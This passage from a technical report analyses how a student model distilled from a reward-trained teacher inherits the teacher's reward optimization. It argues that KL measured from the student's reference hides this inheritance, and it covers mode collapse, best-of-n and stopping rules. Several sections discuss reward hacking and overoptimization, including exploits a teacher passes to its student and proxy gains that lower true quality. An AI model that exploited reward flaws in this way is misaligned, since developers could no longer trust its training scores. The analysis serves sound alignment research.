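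Mixing in uncurated reference data limits how far the generator can move from the reference distribution. If the ratio of curated to reference data, λ, is below 1/(K − 1), the generator's KL divergence from the reference distribution never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K − 1)), no matter how many rounds of training follow. With four choices (K = 4) and one curated sample for every five reference samples (λ = 0.2), that limit is 0.92 nats. The average of exp(r) still remains above its starting value.

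Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images and retrained the generator on 2,500 selected from them. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the generator collapsed to airplanes. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whatever class it chose. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions grew steadily more uneven. Mixing in real images kept the proportions roughly even while the reward still rose. So curation can pass on a side effect of the reward that nobody intended to select for.

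Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, relate a single round of filtered SFT to reinforcement learning. Let R be 1 for answers that pass the filter and 0 for the rest, and let p_ref now stand for whatever wrote the answers. The objective of reinforcement learning is the rate at which the trained model p passes:

J(p) = E_p[R] = E_ref[ (p / p_ref) · R ] ≥ E_ref[ R · log p ] + constant

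The inequality comes from applying u ≥ 1 + log u to u = p/p_ref. Apart from constants, the right-hand side is the average log probability of the answers that passed, which is what SFT on filtered data maximizes. Filtered SFT therefore raises a lower bound on the pass rate.

The derivation requires that R is never negative and that p gives no probability to answers p_ref could not produce. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives a more general bound under a similar condition on coverage. The two sides are equal when p equals p_ref, and the bound loosens as p moves away from p_ref. If the student starts as the model that wrote the answers, any rise in the bound guarantees at least as large a rise in the pass rate. A student distilled from another company's model has no such guarantee, because it does not start as the model that wrote its answers. This was the case in Qin and Springenberg's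 main language experiment, where they trained a Qwen model on 1,000 curated reasoning traces from Google's Gemini Flash. Their method needed the teacher's probabilities for its importance weights, but they could not obtain them, so they used the Qwen starting model in place of the teacher.

A two-lever example shows how much one round of filtering increases reward-seeking. The left lever succeeds half the time, the right lever always succeeds, and the data come from a player who pulls each equally often. Keeping only the successes leaves twice as many right pulls as left ones. A model trained on them pulls right two-thirds of the time and succeeds in 5/6 of its attempts, compared with 3/4 for the original player and 1 for the best policy. SFT improves on the original player but falls short of the best policy because it learns nothing from the discarded failures. Qin and Springenberg's importance-weighted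 version reaches the best policy here, but it stops pulling left entirely.

Repeated filtering also leads to the best option, since the odds of choosing it double each round. Wang and colleagues prove that when a model chooses from a fixed list, it converges to the best option, whether it draws fresh samples after every update or only after many. Their theorem assumes positive rewards, a single best option, a small enough learning rate and exact average updates.

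In Qin and Springenberg's bound, the reward R is 1 for answers a filter keeps and 0 for those it rejects. Without a filter, R is always 1 and the bound is uninformative. The bound is still relevant to a student trained on everything a teacher wrote, because an ideal teacher is equivalent to a filter applied to its reference model. If answers are drawn from the reference model and each is kept with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r is the reward the teacher was trained on and r_max is its highest possible value, the kept answers have exactly the teacher's distribution. In the two-answer example, this filter keeps every A and, on average, one B in nine.

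This equivalence follows from the tilt formula and needs only a bounded reward. It means the student's training data is statistically the same whether the answers come from an ideally reward-trained teacher or from a model without reward training whose answers a judge has filtered with the same reward. Both results therefore apply to plain distillation, to the extent that the teacher is close to the ideal.

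### The case of text-davinci-002

In 2022, text-davinci-002, a model in OpenAI's commercial interface, became an early test of these ideas. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, described how the model concentrated its probability on a few answers where other models spread theirs widely. When asked whether bugs are real, it followed its first line break with the same stock opening more than half the time. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it favoured 97. The post's author first suspected overfitting to instruction data about controversial questions, then moved away from that idea. The original title attributed the behaviour to RLHF.

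The title was wrong about the training method. OpenAI explained that it had made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said the samples came from a mix of previously trained models, probably with very few from base models. A commenter on the correction pointed out that if an RLHF model with the same habits had written the samples, RLHF would still have shaped those habits and fine-tuning would only have copied them. The commenter added that the earlier models might instead have been trained only on human data, or by the same rating method.

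The strongest counter-evidence is a follow-up post by Conjecture researchers, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*. It compared text-davinci-002 with its base model, code-davinci-002, and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The RLHF model did not collapse onto 97. Across two of the original prompts and two new ones, which imitated Python and shell sessions, the base model was not consistently more varied than the others. According to the post, if samples from RLHF models had caused the collapse, an RLHF model should show it as well. The post gives a possible explanation based on the KL penalty in RLHF, which limits how much variety the model can lose and is usually absent from ordinary fine-tuning.

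The follow-up also found that one of the original signs of collapse was not specific to fine-tuned models. In the first post, text-davinci-002 kept ending a story about a Google engineer and a chatbot with someone leaving. The original GPT-3 base model did the same in six of its first ten attempts at low temperature.

A commenter who had used the models to write poetry disagreed with the conclusion, having found text-davinci-003 clearly narrower than text-davinci-002 and much harder to steer away from its default style. The commenter also gave a good reason why the measurements might have missed this. They recorded how uncertain the model was about its next token, and a model can vary its wording freely while every story reaches the same ending. A later update to the post cites GPT-4's technical report, which showed RLHF reducing variety on some tasks.

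The counter-evidence is also incomplete, because text-davinci-003 came out after text-davinci-002 and was at best a stand-in for the models that wrote the rated samples. An earlier RLHF model with a different reward could have had the tendency that text-davinci-003 lacked.

OpenAI never disclosed which models wrote those samples, how it had trained them, or what share of the dataset they made up. The model's narrowness has at least three possible explanations: copying from an RLHF model, the labelers' selection of top-rated samples, and overfitting to a narrow dataset. The second doesn't require RLHF, since keeping only samples rated 7 out of 7 is the kind of filter in Qin and Springenberg's bound. The case shows that supervised fine-tuning alone can make a model very narrow, but not that this model inherited its narrowness from an RLHF-trained teacher. A direct test would need a teacher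 whose training is documented.

### Imitation as a clean start

Imitation does not free the student from the teacher's reward, even though no reward gradient ever reaches the student. Jiang and colleagues likewise describe SFT as learning from demonstrations without an explicit reward. But the teacher's reward has already determined how often each answer appears in the dataset, and the identity for the average update shows that those frequencies have the same effect on the student as explicit reward weights.

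Some formal results answer the objection less directly than they seem to. Jiang and colleagues rewrite the SFT gradient as a policy gradient, with a reward for reproducing the answer in the dataset. The same derivation holds when people wrote the answers, so it is no evidence that a teacher's reward has passed to the student. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, place SFT and direct preference optimization in a single framework of implicit rewards, which also applies regardless of who wrote the data.

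In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) extract a reward from a fine-tuned model. They prove that SFT is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a method for inferring a reward from behaviour, and use this to recover a score for each token. Models trained by reinforcement learning on those scores outperformed the original SFT models on instruction-following benchmarks. An imitation-trained model can therefore contain enough information to recover a reward that is useful for training.

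How much of such a reward comes from the teacher's RLHF is a separate matter. For a perfect student of an ideal teacher, the shift from the student's base model p₀ is

log( p / p₀ ) = r/β + log( p_ref / p₀ ) − log Z

Only the first term is the teacher's reward. The second is the difference between the teacher's reference model and the student's base model, which may come from a different model family.

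The claim that finite samples miss rare exploits is partly right. The flaw in the earlier discussion of KL limits occurs in one in a million answers. A dataset of 52,000 answers, the size of Alpaca, has a 95% chance of containing no example of it, while a dataset of 800,000 has a 45% chance. An exploit triggered only by an unusual kind of prompt can also be missing, even if the teacher nearly always uses it on such prompts.

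Reward training, however, tends to make successful exploits common. If optimizing the proxy reward made the same flaw appear in one in a hundred of the teacher's outputs, the smaller dataset would contain about 520 examples of it. That increase would add only about 0.08 nats to the teacher's KL divergence, so a tight KL limit would not prevent it.

A developer might also not notice such habits by reading the data. The essay *Mode collapse*, which discusses how ChatGPT's output spread into the training of competing models, points out that lost diversity is visible only across a whole body of text. Each answer may look good on its own, so a filter that judges answers one at a time can remove recognizable exploits and still leave an excess of one style.

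## Why KL measured from the student's reference leaves the teacher's share out

A student that copies its teacher starts its own reward training at a recorded KL of zero, however far the teacher had moved from its base model. Standard identities show how much the recorded KL then leaves out. Applying them to distillation is a derivation, not a published finding. It assumes, for simplicity, that the teacher and student share a base model p₀, that the teacher's reward training started directly from p₀, and that the student copies the teacher perfectly.

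Let p_ref be the distilled student, which serves as the reference policy, and p the final model after the student's own reward training. For any answer, log(p/p₀) equals log(p/p_ref) plus log(p_ref/p₀). Averaging over the final model's answers gives

KL( p ‖ p₀ ) = KL( p ‖ p_ref ) + E_p[ log( p_ref / p₀ ) ]

The left side is the total KL, and the first term on the right is the recorded KL. Standard training code estimates only the recorded KL because it compares the final model with p_ref, not p₀. The identity doesn't depend on either simplification and holds for any three models as long as the divergences are finite.

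### The unrecorded term

The last term of the identity averages log(p_ref/p₀) over answers from the final model. It differs from KL(p_ref ‖ p₀), the divergence of the distilled student from the base model, which averages the same log ratio over answers from the student before reward training.

In the two-answer example, the base model gives A and B even odds, and the teacher's tilt makes A nine times as likely as B. If the student copies the teacher and then trains on the same reward with the same penalty, the odds rise to 81 to one, and A has a probability of 98.8%. The recorded KL, measured from the student's reference, is 0.07 nats. The total, measured from the base model, is 0.63 nats, so the unrecorded term is 0.56 nats. This is larger than KL(p_ref ‖ p₀), which is 0.37 nats.

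The gap has a simple form when the reference is an ideal tilt of the base model by the teacher's reward r at penalty β_teacher. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves a version of the identity for a tilted reference, in which the unrecorded term is E_p[r]/β_teacher − log Z. Subtracting the same expression for p_ref gives

unrecorded term = KL( p_ref ‖ p₀ ) + ( E_p[r] − E_ref[r] ) / β_teacher

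The unrecorded term is therefore the teacher's own divergence plus 1/β_teacher times the change in the teacher's reward during the student's training. In the example, the student's training raises A's probability by 0.088, and dividing that by β_teacher = 0.455 gives the missing 0.19 nats.

If the student's training lowers its score on the teacher's reward, the unrecorded term shrinks and can become negative. A developer who trained the 90/10 student back to even odds would record 0.51 nats, even though the final model would be identical to the base model and the total KL from the base would be zero.

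### How tilts combine

Suppose the student's own reward training also reaches its ideal solution, with reward r_S and penalty β_student, while the teacher's reward was r_T. The final model is then

p ∝ p_ref · exp( r_S / β_student ) ∝ p₀ · exp( r_T / β_teacher + r_S / β_student )

The two tilts multiply, so their exponents add. If both stages use the same reward, the result is a single tilt of the base model with

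1/β_effective = 1/β_teacher + 1/β_student

If a teacher was trained at β = 0.1 and a developer then trains its student at β = 0.1, the result is the model that training the base model at β = 0.05 would have produced.

The reference resets described earlier follow the same rule. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive it for image generators in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* and warn that the accumulated tilt can lead a model to exploit flaws in its reward. In distillation, the teacher's RLHF counts as an additional round, which another company may have run with a KL penalty it never published.

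Some distillation methods train the student toward a target that extrapolates beyond the teacher. *DreOPD* (2026), also about image generators, multiplies the teacher's distribution raised to the power λ by a weaker reference's distribution raised to the power 1 − λ. If both distributions are tilts of one base model by the same reward, the result is too. With λ = 2 and a reference that has half the teacher's tilt, the student's target has 1.5 times the teacher's tilt.

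### A worked example in nats

KL divergences generally do not add the way tilts do. Suppose that the rewards of the base model's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Tilting by exp(λr) moves the mean to λ, leaves the variance at 1 and gives a KL divergence from the base model of λ²/2 nats.

If the teacher's tilt is λ = 4 (β = 0.25), its average reward is 4 and its divergence from the base model is 8 nats. The student copies the teacher and then trains on the same reward with a tilt of 2. Rewards under the student's reference have mean 4 and variance 1, so this second stage raises the mean to 6 and the developer records a KL of 2²/2 = 2 nats.

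The combined tilt is 6, so the total KL is 6²/2 = 18 nats. KL measured from the student's reference leaves out 16 of them. The teacher's own divergence accounts for 8, and the other 8 are the second stage's gain of 2 in the teacher's reward, divided by 0.25.

KL divergence grows with the square of the shift's distance from the starting point. Measured from the base model, the first 2 points of reward add 2 nats, but going from 4 to 6 adds 10. A developer who measures from a copied model that already scores 4 records only 2 nats for the same increase.

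Two policies can therefore have the same KL of 2 nats from their references but very different rewards. A policy trained from the base model to 2 nats has an average reward of 2, which about one in 44 of the base model's answers exceeds. A policy trained from the distilled student to 2 nats has an average reward of 6, which only about one in a billion of the base model's answers exceeds.

Adding up the KL recorded at each stage would not give the total either. If four rounds each apply a tilt of 2 and start from a fresh reference, the recorded KL is 2 nats per round, or 8 nats in all. But the tilts add up to 8, which puts the final model 32 nats from the base model.

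### Two different rewards

Teacher and student usually train on different reward models. Suppose that, across the base model's answers to a prompt, the two rewards are jointly normal with variance 1 and correlation ρ. The combined exponent is 4r_T + 2r_S. Half its variance gives the total KL:

( 4² + 2² + 2 · 4 · 2 · ρ ) / 2 = 10 + 8ρ

The recorded KL is 2 nats at every correlation because the teacher's tilt moves the average of the student's reward without changing its spread. The last two columns of the table show the final model's average on each reward, where the base model's average is zero.

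| Correlation ρ | Recorded KL | Total KL | Unrecorded term | Average teacher's reward | Average student's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 18 | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14 | 12 | 5 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The correlation is 1 in the example above, where the student's developer continues the teacher's training with the same reward and records a ninth of the total KL.

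When the correlation between the two rewards is 0.5, the student's reward averages 4 after the developer's training, but it already averaged 2 in the distilled reference. The training also raises the teacher's reward from 4 to 5, although nobody is optimizing it any more. If the teacher's reward overvalued length, for example, answers could keep getting longer even when the student's reward gives length less weight.

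If the two rewards are uncorrelated, training the student doesn't change its score on the teacher's reward. The teacher's 8 nats and the student's 2 add up to the total only in this case.

At −1, the rewards are opposites, and the recorded and total KL are both 2 nats. This agreement is misleading because the teacher's tilt had lowered the developer's reward to −4, and the student's tilt, recorded as 2 nats, raised it only to −2. The final model is therefore worse than the base model by the developer's standard. A student tilt of 4 would have returned the model to the base model, with a recorded KL of 8 nats and a total KL of zero.

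Which row comes closest to practice depends on how similar successive reward models are, and algebra cannot settle that.

### Best-of-n after best-of-n

Best-of-n gives a smaller discrepancy. Suppose a student perfectly imitates a teacher's best-of-64 policy, and its developer then samples 16 answers from the student and keeps the best by the same reward. Each of the 16 is the best of 64 base-model answers, so the final answer is the best of 16 × 64 = 1,024.

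The formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives the 1.8 nats that the developer records for best-of-16 from the student's reference, and 5.9 nats for best-of-1,024 from the base model. The final answer beats a single draw from the reference 94% of the time and a single draw from the base model 99.9% of the time.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) use this rule deliberately in *BOND*. Their method trains a model to imitate its own best-of-n answers, then makes the trained model the new starting point and repeats. Ten ideal rounds with n = 2 amount to best-of-1,024 from the original model, although the KL of each round from its own starting point is only 0.19 nats.

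Sample counts multiply here, whereas tilts add. The two rules are compatible because, as Sessa and colleagues show, best-of-n is itself a tilt. Apart from a correction for repeated answers, its β is 1/(n − 1) and its reward is the logarithm of an answer's quantile, meaning the share of the reference's answers that score no higher. The quantile depends on the reference. An answer at quantile u among the base model's answers is at u⁶⁴ among the imitator's, so its log quantile is 64 times as large. In terms of the base model's log quantile, the best-of-64 tilt has strength 1/β = 63 and the best-of-16 tilt has strength 15 × 64 = 960. The total is 1,023, the strength of the tilt for best-of-1,024.

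The unrecorded term is 4.1 nats, 0.9 more than the 3.2 nats for best-of-64 alone. For best-of-n, this excess is always below 1 nat, because a best-of-64 policy makes no answer more than 64 times as likely as the base model does, so the average log ratio cannot exceed log 64 ≈ 4.2. For an exponential tilt of a normal distribution, the log ratio has no upper limit.

These figures assume that no single answer is likely. When one is, the formula overestimates the divergence, as Beirami and colleagues showed. Suppose the base model gives the highest-scoring answer a probability of 1%. Best-of-1,024 then almost always returns that answer, and the total KL is 4.6 nats instead of the 5.9 given by the formula. The imitator of best-of-64 gives that answer a probability of 47%, so the developer records only 0.75 nats. The recorded share therefore falls from 31% to 16%.

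### The effect on a stopping rule

A developer who cannot afford to measure true quality throughout training may stop at a KL that worked in another project. In the best-of-n law from Gao and colleagues, gold reward is d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL from the starting policy and β is a fitted constant, not the KL penalty. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, chosen only for illustration, gold reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, or 25 nats of KL. That KL is far beyond the range of their experiments, and best-of-n would need about 200 billion samples to reach it.

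Suppose the law holds when the KL is measured from the base model, and the student inherited 8 nats. For aligned tilts of a normal reward, the KL is half the square of the tilt, so the square roots of the inherited and recorded KLs add. The inherited KL accounts for √8 ≈ 2.83 of the 5 units of d, and the remaining 2.17 units correspond to 2.17² ≈ 4.7 nats of recorded KL.

If both stages are best-of-n, the peak moves less. Inheriting 8 nats then corresponds to best-of-8,100, and the total KL from the base model is about 9 nats (log 8,100) more than almost any later recorded KL, so gold reward peaks at 16 recorded nats. The tilted reference's answers vary in reward as much as the base model's, so raising the reward further takes little KL, while nearly all best-of-8,100 answers have similar, very high rewards. The table applies the same law to both cases.

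| Recorded KL at stopping | Total KL, aligned tilts | Gold reward, aligned tilts | Total KL, best-of-n twice | Gold reward, best-of-n twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2.03 | 8 | 2.03 |
| 4.7 | 25 | 2.50 | 14 | 2.33 |
| 16 | 47 | 2.17 | 25 | 2.50 |
| 25 | 61 | 1.70 | 34 | 2.43 |

With aligned tilts, a developer who stops at the borrowed figure of 25 nats ends with a gold reward of 1.70, below the 2.03 the student had before any reward training of its own. Subtracting the inherited 8 nats and stopping at 17 would still overshoot, with a total of 48 nats. With best-of-n in both stages, stopping at 25 loses very little gold reward because the curve is flat near its peak.

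Fitting the law to the student's own training would give the right stopping point but could lead a developer to misidentify the cause of the lost reward. For aligned tilts, the gain over the reference again has the form d(α′ − βd), with d now measured from the reference and α′ = α − 2β√8 ≈ 0.43. The curve has the usual shape but rises less steeply and peaks earlier. Gao and colleagues attribute a gap between the proxy's slope and α to noise in the proxy, so a developer who follows them could blame the student's reward model for a loss caused by the teacher's earlier optimization. If the student had inherited more than 25 nats, α′ would be negative and gold reward would fall from the first step.

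### Where the arithmetic fails

Tilts add even when rewards are not normally distributed, but the figures of 18 and 16 nats depend on normal rewards. If rewards have an upper limit, the total KL levels off as the model concentrates on the best answers. In the two-answer example, it cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many rounds of training follow.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, tested how close real reward scores come to a normal distribution. They used an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat. The scores were approximately normal, with some left skew and no sign of a heavy upper tail. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best of these in 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This supports the normal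 approximation for one reward model, but the texts came from a finished chat model, so the test provides little evidence about the rewards of a base model's answers.

When rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential, KL may be almost useless as a measure of optimization. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then reach any average reward with a KL as close to zero as one likes. The policy gives an answer with an enormous reward t a probability of about c/t, which adds about c to the average but changes the policy less and less as t grows. A teacher could exploit such a reward heavily and pass the exploit to its student while the total KL stayed near zero. The ideal tilt does not exist in this case because its normalizing constant is infinite.

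Imperfect imitation reduces the inherited share, though not in proportion. If the student copies a fraction c of the teacher's tilt of 4, the unrecorded term in the example with identical rewards is 8c² + 8c nats. A student that copies a quarter of the tilt is 0.5 nats from the base model before its own training, but afterward the unrecorded term is 2.5 nats, more than the 2 nats recorded. Real students also pick up formatting and knowledge from the teacher and introduce copying errors. The unrecorded term includes all of these, so it measures inherited reward optimization only when the teacher's reward accounts for the whole difference between p_ref and p₀.

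Reward training is also imperfect, but nearly optimal training still ends close to the combined tilt. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a formula by which a policy 0.1 short of the best possible penalized objective, at a penalty of 0.5, is only 0.2 nats from the ideal policy.

Two training methods with the same ideal solution can produce policies of different quality if training does not reach that solution. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a summarization experiment in which a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the dataset's summaries 78.1% of the time with repeated reference resets and 62.2% with a fixed reference. Weakening the penalty on the fixed reference did not close the gap, although in theory it leads to the same policy as the resets. Ackermann and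 colleagues attribute this to resets steering training toward regions where the proxy is more accurate. A distilled student's gold reward may likewise depend on its training path as well as its total KL.

The identity holds for each prompt separately, but the average over prompts is harder to interpret because the teacher's tilt may be strong on some prompts and absent on others. Suppose the rewards in both stages are identical, and the teacher's tilt in the example is 4 on half the prompts and zero on the rest. The total is then 18 nats on the first half and 2 on the second. The average is 10 nats, the same as for uncorrelated rewards with a tilt of 4 on every prompt.

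### The objection that nothing escapes

KL is defined relative to the reference, so by definition the recorded figure leaves nothing out. The figure is accurate, and the earlier limits on how much further training can change the reference still hold. A developer who measures quality directly during training can also find the right stopping point without knowing anything about the teacher.

KL from the reference is misleading when someone uses it for a purpose that requires a common starting point. Suppose two developers each report a KL of 2 nats, but one started from a model trained on human-written answers and the other from a distilled model. Their models may not be equally optimized, and a stopping point found by one developer may not suit the other. The name "reference" encourages people to assume otherwise because it suggests a neutral starting point.

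Using the base model as the reference is also a convention. KL is always measured relative to a chosen reference, and the base model's pretraining text may already contain answers from earlier chatbots. The shared base model still works for this comparison, which only requires a reference from before the teacher's reward training.

Practitioners already recognize this issue when they change the reference themselves. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in reinforcement learning, warns that refreshing the reference "changes what KL means" and weakens the anchor to the original model. It recommends keeping the reference fixed and either strengthening the penalty or stopping earlier.

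In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student already distilled from DeepSeek's R1, using a small KL penalty of 0.0001. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, the researchers reset the reference to a recent version of the model, because the KL term could otherwise dominate the loss and block useful changes. Each reset returned the recorded KL to zero. Even before the first reset, it excluded what the student had copied from R1. Since both models' rewards came mostly from checks of correctness, much of the unrecorded shift may be a gain in ability that NVIDIA wanted.

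*What Broke & Why* advises keeping the reference fixed. This would have avoided the resets, but the KL would still have left out the teacher's share because the reference would have been the distilled student.

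## Telling inherited reward pressure from capability, format and style

Measuring KL from the base model instead of the distilled reference would include the teacher's contribution, but also the format and knowledge that the student learned from fine-tuning. KL from the base model therefore usually overstates inherited proxy pressure, which is only the part of the student's shift that comes from the teacher's optimization of a proxy reward.

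A large KL from the base model doesn't by itself show that a reward was involved, because training on human-written answers also moves a model. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) found that human-written answers had a higher perplexity (a lower average probability per token) under Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama2-13B-chat than answers to the same questions from GPT-4, Claude 3.5 or the two models themselves. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) found that training on higher-perplexity answers was associated with larger drops in performance on tasks outside the training data. Perplexity is an imperfect measure of how far answers are from a model's own distribution, because it also rises when writers vary more among themselves.

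### Splitting the shift

Let q be the teacher, q₀ the teacher's base model and p₀ the student's base model. For any answer,

log( q / p₀ ) = log( q / q₀ ) + log( q₀ / p₀ )

The term log(q/q₀) captures the effect of everything the teacher's developer did after pretraining. log(q₀/p₀) is the difference between the two pretrained models, which may have been trained on different text and learned different facts and habits. The average of the left side, log(q/p₀), over the teacher's answers is KL(q ‖ p₀), which measures how far a perfect student would shift.

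In the two-answer example, the teacher gives A 90% and is 0.37 nats from its base model, which gives each answer 50%. If the student's base model gives A only 20%, a student that matches the teacher exactly ends up 1.15 nats from its own base model, and the extra 0.78 nats come from the difference between the two base models. If the student's base model already gives A 80%, the same student ends up only 0.04 nats away, which is 0.33 less than the teacher, again because the base models differ. KL from the base model can therefore overstate the teacher's contribution, or understate it if, for example, the student's pretraining text already contained many chatbot answers.

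Post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning as well as reward training, so log(q/q₀) needs a further split. With q_pre for the teacher's checkpoint just before reward training,

log( q / q₀ ) = log( q / q_pre ) + log( q_pre / q₀ )

Only log(q/q_pre) reflects the reward, and for an ideal teacher it equals r/β − log Z. If the developer alternated reward training with fine-tuning on the model's own answers, as DeepSeek did for R1, q_pre has to be a checkpoint from before the first round of reward training, because a later one would already contain some of the reward's effect.

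### How much of a fine-tuning shift is ordinary

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. They trained dozens of models from Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. The reinforcement learning runs rewarded only correct results and had no KL penalty. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning lost a good deal of theirs.

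KL from the starting model predicted how much a model forgot, whichever method had trained it. A quadratic curve in KL explained 71% of the variation among the language models and 96% in a small experiment on images of digits. (This KL averages over the starting model's outputs, the reverse of the usual recorded KL. The usual direction did almost as well on the digits, at 93%.)

The digit experiment also shows how a model can move without any gain in reward. The task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and any label of the right parity counted as correct. One SFT run used the label 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. A network that had already learned the task perfectly, and spread its probability evenly over all five correct labels, would have to move log 5 ≈ 1.6 nats to adopt this convention, though its answers would be no more correct. Much of what a student copies from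 any writer, human or model, is this kind of convention.

The evidence from the language models is less clear because the SFT models were themselves distilled from reward-trained teachers, with mathematics answers from DeepSeek R1 and science answers from GPT-4o. The experiment shows that distilled students can move far, but not how much of that movement came from the teachers' rewards. Shenfeld and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the outputs of an RL-trained model. It matched reinforcement learning's balance between accuracy and forgetting, so the distribution it imitated mattered more than the fact that it was trained by imitation.

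Fine-tuning can cause forgetting even without an outside teacher. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters either on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model or on the models' own correct answers. Both kinds of SFT caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting but also the gain on the target task. The size of a student's shift therefore depends partly on the learning rate its developer chose.

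In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a base model and its fine-tuned version the same text and compared their next-token probabilities at every position. For Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics, more than 83% of positions barely changed under one reinforcement learning recipe, and more than 98% under a more restrictive one. SFT changed many more positions, throughout the answer, and more often promoted tokens that were unlikely under the base model.

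The few changes from reinforcement learning mattered a great deal. Letting the RL model choose under 4% of the tokens in the base model's answers raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, about the level of the RL model trained with the restrictive recipe. (This count leaves out positions where both models chose the same token.)

KL divergence adds up over tokens, so a small change at many tokens can outweigh a large change at a few. Suppose a new style adds 0.05 nats at each of 1,000 tokens and a reward-driven habit adds 1 nat at each of five. The habit then accounts for only 5 of the 55 nats. Meng and colleagues took their SFT data from DeepSeek R1, so they compared direct reward training with distillation from a reward-trained teacher. They rewarded correct mathematical answers. A reward learned from human preferences could well produce a more diffuse change, since length and tone affect the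 whole answer.

Students also copy a teacher's grammar. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained GPT-2 students on the outputs of five larger models and tried to tell from a student's text which model had taught it. Their best method counted common sequences of four parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun, verb. A simple classifier using these templates was right about 50–70% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. It beat a classifier based on word sequences on every task except general instructions, where word sequences did slightly better. (The exact accuracies differ between the paper's text and its table.)

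Checking which teacher gave the student's text the highest probability did not reliably identify the right one. The teacher Gemma even assigned much lower probability to its own student's summaries than to those of other students. A student can therefore show clear signs of its teacher that comparing probabilities does not detect. The study did not compare any teacher with its earlier checkpoints, so the templates may come from pretraining, instruction data or a reward.

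### Four measures of reward pressure

Each measure below captures a different aspect of the reward's effect. The first three definitions are this report's own. The examples use the teacher from the earlier calculation with normal rewards (tilt of 4, β of 0.25, KL divergence of 8 nats from the base model) and a student that copies it perfectly.

The *reward gain* is the student's average score on the teacher's proxy reward minus the base model's, divided by the standard deviation of the base model's scores. The division makes gains comparable across reward models with different scales. The example student's gain is 4. Calculating the gain requires the teacher's reward model, which commercial developers rarely publish. The gain also includes any improvement that raises the score, so a student that has only learned to answer the question will score far above a base model that rambles.

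The *matching n* is the number of base-model answers best-of-n would have to choose from to reach the student's average score. If rewards are normally distributed, a gain of 1 standard deviation corresponds to an n of about 4, 2 to about 27, 3 to about 440 and 4 to about 18,000. Matching n is easier to picture than a score and shows how quickly pressure grows with the gain, but it is very sensitive to format. If only 1% of the base model's outputs are proper answers, best-of-n needs 69 draws for an even chance of finding one. A student trained on human answers would therefore get a large matching n without any reward pressure.

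The *proxy–gold gap* is the student's gain in proxy reward minus its gain in gold reward, both in standard deviations. Improvements that raise both equally cancel out. If the correlation between proxy and gold in the example is 0.5, the student gains 4 on the proxy and 2 on gold, so the gap is 2. The gap measures how much of the proxy gain is spurious, but a positive gap does not mean that the teacher was overoptimized, since even mild selection by an imperfect proxy raises the proxy more than the gold reward. Measuring the gap requires a trustworthy gold reward, and a developer who had one could train on it directly.

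The *checkpoint ratio* is log(q/q_pre), the log-ratio of the teacher to its own checkpoint before reward training. It can score any answer, including one the student wrote. For an ideal teacher, the average ratio over the student's answers minus the average over the base model's answers is

( E_student[r] − E_base[r] ) / β

The constant log Z cancels. In the example, the difference is 4/0.25 = 16 nats. This is twice the teacher's KL because the base model's answers have an average ratio of −8. The checkpoint ratio doesn't need a reward model, and it excludes differences between base models and anything the teacher learned before its reward training. Averaged over the final model's answers, it also gives the reward's contribution to the term that recorded KL leaves out.

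The reward gain and matching n can be misleading when the student is compared with a raw base model. It is better to compare it with a second student, trained from the same base model on answers that no reward had shaped, because both students will then have learned to answer properly.

### Reading a reward from two checkpoints

Researchers have used the checkpoint ratio as a training signal, which is a practical test of whether it contains the reward's effect. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, wanted to train a small model with reinforcement learning and pass the improvement to a larger one. In their method, the student writes an answer, and both of the teacher's checkpoints give probabilities to the tokens the student considers most likely at each position. A token's reward is its log probability under the later checkpoint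 minus its log probability under the earlier one. A KL penalty with weight α holds the student near its own starting point p_S. The ideal result is

p ∝ p_S · ( q / q_pre )^(1/α)

The student therefore receives the tilt from the teacher's reward without the rest of the teacher.

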